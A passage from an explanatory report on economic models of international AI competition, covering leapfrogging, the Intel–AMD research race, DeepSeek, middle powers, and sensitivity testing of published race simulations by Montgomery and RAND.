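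The former leader may then drop out. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the second stage costs 20 a year, a firm completes it at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm alone in the second stage can expect a profit of 54.5, but if both firms reach it, each can expect only 28.6. A firm still in the first stage has to weigh that smaller profit against the cost of reaching the second stage and the risk that its rival finishes first.

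### A new method that the leader ignores

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains why success with one technology can make a country lose the lead in the next. In the paper's model, Britain leads the United States in manufacturing and improves through practice, so its lead keeps growing. Then a new method appears that will eventually be better but is at first worse than the one experienced British producers already use.

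Suppose a British worker makes 100 units with the old method and anyone can make 80 with the new one. British firms have no reason to switch. But if British wages are 1.5 times American wages, an American firm using the new method produces each unit for 17 percent less than a British firm using the old one. American firms therefore adopt the new method and start learning to use it better. If their productivity rises by 20 percent a year and Britain's by 5 percent, American productivity overtakes Britain's after about 1.7 years.

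Leapfrogging generally requires the new method to be worse at first than the leader's current one, but close enough that the follower's lower wages make up for the difference. The follower must then learn faster than the leader for long enough to pass it. A modeller can represent this by tracking each country's experience with each method separately and letting each country use whichever is more profitable, since nobody leapfrogs if the rules make every country switch at once.

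Brezis and colleagues apply this to the Dutch, who led in shipping and banking and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. In 1993 they also thought Japan might be overtaking the United States, but it didn't.

The argument fits AI less well than cotton. In the model, whatever one firm learns benefits every firm in its country, so no firm will accept early losses to learn. A large AI company keeps much of what it learns and can afford to try a new method alongside the old one.

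### Intel and AMD

A follower can also catch up because it gets more from each dollar it spends on research. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates a model of Intel and AMD, which made almost all PC processors between 1993 and 2004. AMD spent about a quarter as much as Intel on research, but from 1999 its processors were about as good as Intel's and sometimes better.

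In the model, each firm tries every quarter to improve its processor by 20 percent. If it invests *x*, it succeeds with probability

*ax*/(1 + *ax*)

where *a* is its efficiency at innovation. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a survey of such models, give the estimates as 0.0010 for Intel and 0.0019 for AMD. If Intel invests 1,000, it has a 50 percent chance of success. With a quarter of that budget, AMD has a 32 percent chance. At Intel's efficiency, it would have only 20 percent.

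A firm that is far enough behind gets a further boost, which grows with the square root of its distance from the leader. The boost represents how easy it is to follow, since Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other. If it doubles AMD's efficiency, AMD's chance of success rises to 49 percent, almost level with Intel's. When Goettler and Gordon removed the boost, the firm that was behind eventually gave up.

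Goettler and Gordon estimated each firm's efficiency from the results it achieved with its research budget, so AMD's estimate includes anything that helped it and does not prove that it had better engineers. The budgets come from annual reports and may also cover research on other products.

Even when AMD had the faster processor, its share of sales never exceeded 22 percent. In the model, this is because the average buyer would pay $194 more for Intel's brand. A country could similarly build the best AI model and still earn much less than its rival.

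### Investment that rivals don't see

If a leader always matched its follower's spending immediately, the follower could not catch up by spending more. A modeller can instead have countries react to old information, such as what their rivals invested a year ago. The follower then gains on the leader by its extra growth rate multiplied by the length of the delay. If secret investment adds 5 percentage points to its annual growth, the follower needs about 23 months of secrecy to overcome a 10 percent lead.

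*Preemption Games with Private Information* models races in which each player's progress is hidden and comes in random jumps. In such a race, a rival that appears to be standing still may already have moved ahead. The paper finds that stronger patent rights don't necessarily lead inventors to disclose more.

### Was DeepSeek a surprise contender?

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek estimated that training V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. That is the price of renting chips for 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, or about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips it used. The estimate excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the much higher cost of buying the chips.

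DeepSeek had published V3 and this figure in December, a month before the shares of American chip companies plunged. The surprise therefore arose partly because investors were late to pay attention.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both reason through a problem before answering, which made it less important to have trained the largest model. This method may have devalued the leader's experience, but OpenAI, the leader, introduced it, whereas the leader in Brezis and colleagues' model ignores the new technology. DeepSeek showed that a follower could reproduce the method quickly and cheaply, but it did not take the lead.

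The Chinese open-weight models of 2026 have not taken the lead either. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 64 days at its release. At the rate of progress Mozilla found for closed models, that gap corresponds to a lead of about 30 percent in the length of tasks that models can complete. With monthly shocks of 0.03 and no feedback, a follower that far behind would have about a 10 percent chance of being ahead two years later, or 26 percent if the shocks were twice as large. These figures are not a forecast, because the size of the shocks is an assumption, but a change of leader would not require anything extraordinary.

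Open AI models such as DeepSeek and its successors have greatly reduced the cost of following the leaders. A country that downloads one pays nothing for training, although it still needs the chips to run it. Späth compares the effect to a rubber band, because open models keep pulling second-tier countries back to within months of the leaders. Whether this continues depends on how well the leading companies can stop others from copying their models. In a model of the race, the effect of open AI models therefore belongs in the catch-up rule or the follower's costs.

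### Middle powers

Cheap open models have also revived hopes for countries other than the United States and China. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, written for Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that rising military budgets could help smaller AI industries mature, as Cold War contracts did for Silicon Valley. Governments also want AI that no foreign power can switch off. If investors lose faith in expensive frontier models, they could fund cheaper ones that more countries can afford to develop.

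Bego distinguishes a race to build the most advanced AI from races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Ukraine is a good example, though it depends on foreign systems such as Starlink. According to Späth, more than 200 Ukrainian companies help produce AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 the army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines, a first in military history.

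Investment in defence start-ups is too small to make a middle power a contender for the most advanced AI. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capitalists between January and October 2025, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. But large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Bego's forecast of more contenders also covers only the near term, assumes steady technical progress and leaves out AGI, so it excludes the feedback that would be most likely to reduce their number.

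Cheaper technology doesn't necessarily bring in new competitors. In the contest with different unit costs, a country enters if its cost is low enough compared with its rivals' costs. If open models halve everyone's costs, the limit for entry halves too, and the same countries stay out. Middle powers gain only if open models cut their costs by a larger proportion than the leaders'. That is plausible for a country that would otherwise have to train a model from scratch, but open models don't help with chips or electricity.

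Späth doubts that any state except the United States and China can secure every layer of AI, from chip manufacturing to data and skilled staff, however much it spends. Several of these layers are each controlled by one or two suppliers. Other countries therefore have to depend on somebody, though they can choose whom and negotiate the terms. Some control a layer that the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. This gives them influence over the race without making them competitors in it.

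Whether middle powers should pool their money depends on how much of it goes to fixed costs. Suppose four countries have 250 each and innovate as efficiently as Intel did in Goettler and Gordon's model. Working separately, each has a 20 percent chance of success per quarter, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 59 percent. A joint project with 1,000 has only a 50 percent chance. But if every project must first spend 200 on basic infrastructure, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds falls to 18 percent, against 44 percent for the joint project. Pooling therefore makes most sense for training large models, where fixed costs are high, while separate attempts may work better for applications.

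Wanting national control makes it harder for countries to pool resources. Bego warns that they may build incompatible systems for the sake of sovereignty, which would mean paying the fixed costs several times over. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would still be far behind, since in Pilz and colleagues' data they had less AI supercomputing power combined than China alone.

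## Testing how far the results depend on the assumptions

A surprise contender in a simulation can be the product of luck, of a breakthrough or of an accounting rule, and the table of results looks much the same in each case. To find out which it is, a modeller has to change the assumptions and run the model again. It makes sense to start with the cheapest changes:

1. the horizon
2. the starting values
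3. the number of runs
4. the ranges of the parameters
5. the form of the equations

Before changing any assumptions, the modeller should write down the conclusion in a form that a run of the model could disprove, such as "two or three of the five countries dominate". After each change, the modeller records whether the conclusion still holds. If it fails when the race lasts a few months longer, fine-tuning the parameters is of little use.

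### Changing one thing at a time

Uncertainty analysis measures how much a result varies when the inputs vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause the variation. *Sensitivity analysis of models*, a guide from the European Commission's modelling centre, recommends doing both together. Running a model thousands of times with random inputs, known as a Monte Carlo simulation, shows only how much the result varies. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026), a review of investment models, therefore counts such a simulation as a global sensitivity analysis only if the modeller then compares the inputs with the outputs.

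The most common method is to change one input and hold the rest fixed, but this can miss the cause of a result. In the earlier example of RAND's development flywheel, a lead grows if the product of the two gain rates, β and ρ, exceeds 0.028. If a modeller starts with both at zero and raises only one of them, even to its maximum of 1, the product is still zero and the lead shrinks. If both are raised to 0.2, the product is 0.04 and the lead grows.

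The problem gets worse with more inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible inputs as a cube with the modeller's best guess at the centre. Changing one input at a time only tests points inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube, and with ten it fills 0.25 percent. With the twelve parameters that Sytsma varies, it fills 0.03 percent.

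Many modellers still change one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that at least a fifth had done so in a model where this doesn't work. In Kozlova and Yeomans' sample of 131 papers, 66 percent used this method and only four papers used a global method, which varies all the inputs together. Sytsma's simulations do vary them together, so they are suitable for a sensitivity analysis.

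### The horizon

Changing when the race ends changes the headline result of both models.

| Model | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries | 60 months | No country dominates |
| Five countries | 120 months, as published | Two or three dominate |
| Five countries | About 138 months | All five dominate |
| RAND | 10 years | About 25% of runs reach a 100-fold income gap |
| RAND | 20 years, as published | 51% |
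| RAND | No end | At most 79% |

In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race*, no country can get near the threshold of one billion within 60 months. If a country held half of all returns and invested the maximum from the first month, which is far better than any country does, it would grow by 15 percent a month and have a capability of about 4,400 by month 60. Its return would be 16 million, or 119 million if it then stopped investing.

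A longer race has the opposite effect. The lowest final return in the ten published runs is Russia's 182 million in run 9. Countries that invest the maximum grow by at least 10 percent a month, and at that rate Russia would need about 18 more months to reach a billion. In the three runs where Germany falls short, it would need about two more months at full investment. So Germany is an occasional contender at month 120, but would become a regular one soon afterwards and one of five dominant countries by about month 138. To check this, a reader first has to fix the crash that occurs when no country is left in the race.

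Montgomery doubled the horizon from 60 to 120 months and raised the growth settings and the return multiplier. The tenfold rise in the multiplier equals about 20 months of growth at 12 percent a month. Montgomery notes that India and Russia do better than in the previous version but doesn't give that version's results. The longer horizon was clearly necessary for any country to dominate. A reader would have to undo the other changes, separately and in combination, to find out how much they contributed.

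The choice of horizon affects how many countries reach the threshold more than it affects the order in which they reach it. A modeller could therefore report the month each country crosses the threshold and let readers choose their own stopping date.

RAND's result also depends on the time horizon, though less strongly. Runs with self-reinforcing technology take about 10 years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, so stopping at year 10 would probably remove about half of them. With no end date, every lead that really widens by itself would eventually pass 100-fold. Sytsma classifies 79 percent of leads as self-widening, but some of these may shrink once hardware runs short, so 79 percent is an upper limit on the share that would pass 100-fold.

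### Starting values

In Montgomery's simulation, the countries with the highest starting capabilities dominate most often. No rule in the program mentions a country by name, so if Russia and the United States swapped starting numbers, they would also swap their chances of dominating. The simulation can show how much an early advantage matters under its rules, but it isn't evidence that the United States and China have one.

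A useful test is to draw the starting values at random. If each capability were drawn from within 25 percent of Montgomery's figure, India (0.7) would start ahead of Germany (0.8) in about 27 percent of runs. In some of those, India would probably replace Germany as the surprise contender. A range of 25 percent is modest, given that Montgomery provides no data for any of the starting values.

The results depend on the overall level of the countries' starting capabilities as well as their order. Growth depends on investment and on capability shares, which stay the same if every country's capability doubles. Each country would then follow the same path about six months earlier, until the special rules near the threshold apply. Raising all the starting values is therefore another way of lengthening the race.

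Sytsma ran the equivalent test in RAND's model by varying the length of the head start. Averaged over fast and slow capital, the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap rises from 42 percent with a three-month head start to 60 percent with a two-year one. That is a substantial effect, but the conclusion that both outcomes are possible still holds.

### The number of runs

Ten runs of the five-country model are enough to show that Germany and India don't have the same chance of dominating, because a result of seven to nothing would be very unlikely if they did. But they give only a rough idea of how large each country's chance is, and the one-run difference between the United States and China, which start level, is just luck.

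India dominated within 120 months in none of the ten runs, but by the usual statistical standard that result is compatible with any chance up to about 26 percent. If its true chance were 26 percent, India would still fail in all ten runs about 5 percent of the time, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. Germany's seven out of ten is compatible with any chance from 35 to 93 percent.

The program is small enough to run thousands of times, so more runs would fix this. If India failed in 300 runs out of 300, the upper limit on its chance of success would fall to 1 percent. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, suggest testing whether a given number of runs is enough by repeating the analysis with fresh sets of runs and checking how much the results change. They note that modellers may have to rely on rules of thumb instead when a model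 takes a lot of computing time to run.

Sytsma ran 500 simulations for each combination of head start and capital speed, so a figure of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The share of runs in which the lead shrinks varies from 20 to 24 percent between combinations, which could easily be chance. The share with 100-fold gaps rises from 42 to 60 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. More runs would make these figures more precise, but would not correct any error caused by wrong settings.

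### The parameter ranges

Newman and colleagues compared seven methods of global sensitivity analysis on three environmental models and found that the choice of parameter ranges was particularly critical with every method. In RAND's model, the range for λ₁ matters most. When λ₁ is above zero, a lead in technology reinforces itself.

#### Sorting the runs by outcome

Monte Carlo filtering is a simple way to find which inputs matter. The modeller splits the runs into those that produced the outcome of interest and those that did not, then compares the inputs of the two groups. An input that has similar values in both groups has little influence on its own. Sytsma's published totals are detailed enough to allow this comparison for three inputs.

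| Input | Among runs that reach a 100-fold gap | Among all other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | 96% | About 28% |
| Two-year head start | 30% | 20% |
| Fast capital | 54% | 46% |

Self-reinforcing technology separates the two groups far better than the head start or the speed of capital does. With the individual runs, we could make the same comparison for learning, reinvestment and the hardware limit.

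#### How the range produces the headline

Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Technology is self-reinforcing when λ₁ is above zero, which is true for 62.5 percent of that range and so for about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of these, 1,942 (about 78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 (between 5 and 6 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. The overall figure of 51 percent is an average of these two rates, so it depends on how much of the chosen range for λ₁ lies above zero.

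The table shows roughly what would happen if the upper limit were different and everything else stayed the same.

| Upper limit of λ₁ | Draws with self-reinforcing technology | Runs that reach a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 to 6% |
| 0.10 | 25% | At most 24% |
| 0.25 | 45% | At most 38% |
| 0.50, as published | 62.5% | 51% |
| 1.00 | 77% | At least 61% |

The figures for 0.10 and 0.25 are maximums because they are based on the assumption that 78 percent of the self-reinforcing runs would still reach a 100-fold gap. The true proportion would be lower, since a λ₁ of 0.05 widens a lead much more slowly than one of 0.4. For the same reason, the figure for an upper limit of 1 is a minimum.

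An even draw also treats every value in the range as equally likely. Sytsma's central estimate, from historical research, is that a technology gap shrinks by 15 percent a year (−0.15), and Sytsma calls the upper limit much less certain and without precedent. But the midpoint of the range is +0.10, so technology reinforces itself in the typical run. A modeller who thought this unlikely could keep the same limits and draw values near −0.15 more often.

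Sytsma also draws each parameter independently of the others, an assumption that Newman and colleagues call debatable. If knowledge leaks easily between two countries, for example, leads in technology and in deployment might both shrink quickly. Independent draws would produce too few cases in which both leads shrink quickly or both last.

#### Where the limit of 0.50 comes from

The upper limit is the product of four numbers:

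0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.525

The four values are the share of the extra progress that the follower fails to copy (0.25), the share that matters for technology in general (0.5), the speed-up from automated research (4) and the current growth of AI software (1.4).

Some of these values have better support than others. The speed-up of 4 comes from a range of 3 to 6, and that range alone would put the limit anywhere between 0.35 and 0.88. For the 0.5, Sytsma cites estimates that better algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of improvements in leading AI, which would give a limit between 0.42 and 0.63. The 0.25 is simply an assumption. If the follower copied all but 5 percent of the extra progress, the limit would be about 0.10, and at most 24 percent of runs would reach a 100-fold gap.

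People who argue over whether early leads last disagree about how much of a lead survives copying. The simulation uses a guess at this number as an input, so it assumes part of the answer. Better data on this number would improve the model more than better data on capital or depreciation. The data would have to cover both leader and follower, since evidence that AI speeds up research at one company doesn't show how much of the benefit its rivals miss.

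#### Sytsma's own checks

Sytsma does not present the 51 percent as a forecast. The ranges are deliberately wide to avoid excluding important scenarios, and the main claim is that dominance is possible through several routes but not inevitable. That claim still holds with a lower limit for λ₁, because 82 runs reached a 100-fold gap without self-reinforcing technology. Even with a limit of 0.10, most such gaps would probably still involve self-reinforcing technology, though by a smaller margin. But the 51 percent can't be read as the odds of dominance, because it depends on the limit chosen.

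Sytsma also reports that lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the proportion of self-widening leads by less than one percentage point. Widening the range for annual depreciation from 7–12 percent to 1–25 percent makes no material difference. Sytsma also changed key parameters in each illustrative scenario by 20 percent in either direction, and at least 80 of the 81 simulations per scenario kept the same type of outcome.

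These checks are reassuring about the parameters they cover, but they leave out the most important case, a negative λ₁. Capital's share and its rate of wear mainly affect how quickly income follows technology, so the equations would suggest that changing them has only a small effect. In the scenario with self-reinforcing technology, λ₁ is 0.1, so when it is varied by 20 percent it ranges only from 0.08 to 0.12 and stays positive.

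Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether a modeller has made the uncertainty in the inputs look larger or smaller than it is. One sign of this is an output that makes no sense. Newman and colleagues' crop model sometimes produced plants with impossibly many leaves, so they narrowed the parameter ranges until it no longer did. In RAND's model, a λ₁ of 0.5 can produce a technology ratio with 6,000 digits, which is a similar sign. A modeller could lower the limit on λ₁, but the problem may be in the equation.

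### The form of the equations

Changing an equation is the most demanding test, because there are endless alternatives and each needs a reason. In the five-country model, an obvious equation to change is the return formula, which makes returns fall as investment rises. Suppose a modeller replaces its e^(1 − *q*) with 1 + *q*, where *q* is investment. The United States' starting return changes little, from 14,918 to 16,000, but at maximum investment each unit of capability earns 30,000 instead of 3,679.

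That difference equals about 18 months of growth at 12 percent a month, roughly the margin by which Russia missed the threshold in its worst run. The new formula also gives the leaders a larger share at the start, which would slow the others somewhat. Even so, four or five countries would probably dominate by month 120 in most runs. Correcting the formula could therefore overturn the finding of an oligopoly even if the horizon stays the same.

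#### Catch-up that strengthens with the gap

In RAND's model, a modeller could let catch-up strengthen as the gap widens, which Sytsma notes would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. A simple version for technology alone, leaving out the head start and learning from deployment, is

d*x*/d*t* = (λ₁ − *cx*)*x*

Here *x* is the log gap in technology and *c* is how much catch-up strengthens per unit of *x*. If *c* is 0.05, a follower whose technology is 2.7 times worse closes an extra 5 percent of the log gap each year, and one whose technology is 7.4 times worse closes an extra 10 percent. The gap stops growing when *x* equals λ₁/*c*.

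Suppose λ₁ is 0.2 and the leader's technology is 1.65 times as good at the start.

| *c* | Leader's advantage after 20 years | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 billion-fold | No limit |
| 0.02 | 1,700-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 0.05 | 35-fold | 55-fold |
| 0.10 | 6.7-fold | 7.4-fold |

Whether the final gap is "very large" therefore depends on *c*. The gap stays below 100-fold if *c* is more than about 0.043, or more than about 0.11 when λ₁ is at its maximum of 0.5. Both values are below the 15 percent a year that Sytsma uses as the central rate of catch-up, but nobody has measured *c*.

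With this change, a small lead still grows by itself whenever λ₁ is positive, and a follower stuck at a seventh of the leader's level is still far behind. But the number of 100-fold gaps could fall substantially. Sytsma describes the original equations as an approximation around a reference point, so they are most reliable for gaps close to that point. If the reference point is near equality, a 100-fold gap is far outside the range where the approximation works well.

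Catch-up could also weaken as the gap widens. Suppose the log gap shrinks by 10 percent a year when the countries are almost level, but this rate falls by 10 percentage points for each unit of *x*. A lead of less than 2.7-fold then disappears, while a larger one grows. If the leader's head start adds 0.5 a year to the log gap, a six-month head start produces a lead of about 1.3-fold, which fades. A head start of two and a half years produces a lead of more than 3-fold, even with catch-up during that time, and this lead keeps growing. Whether the lead lasts would then depend on the length of the head start, whereas in Sytsma's simulations the lead shrinks in about a fifth of runs however long the head start is.
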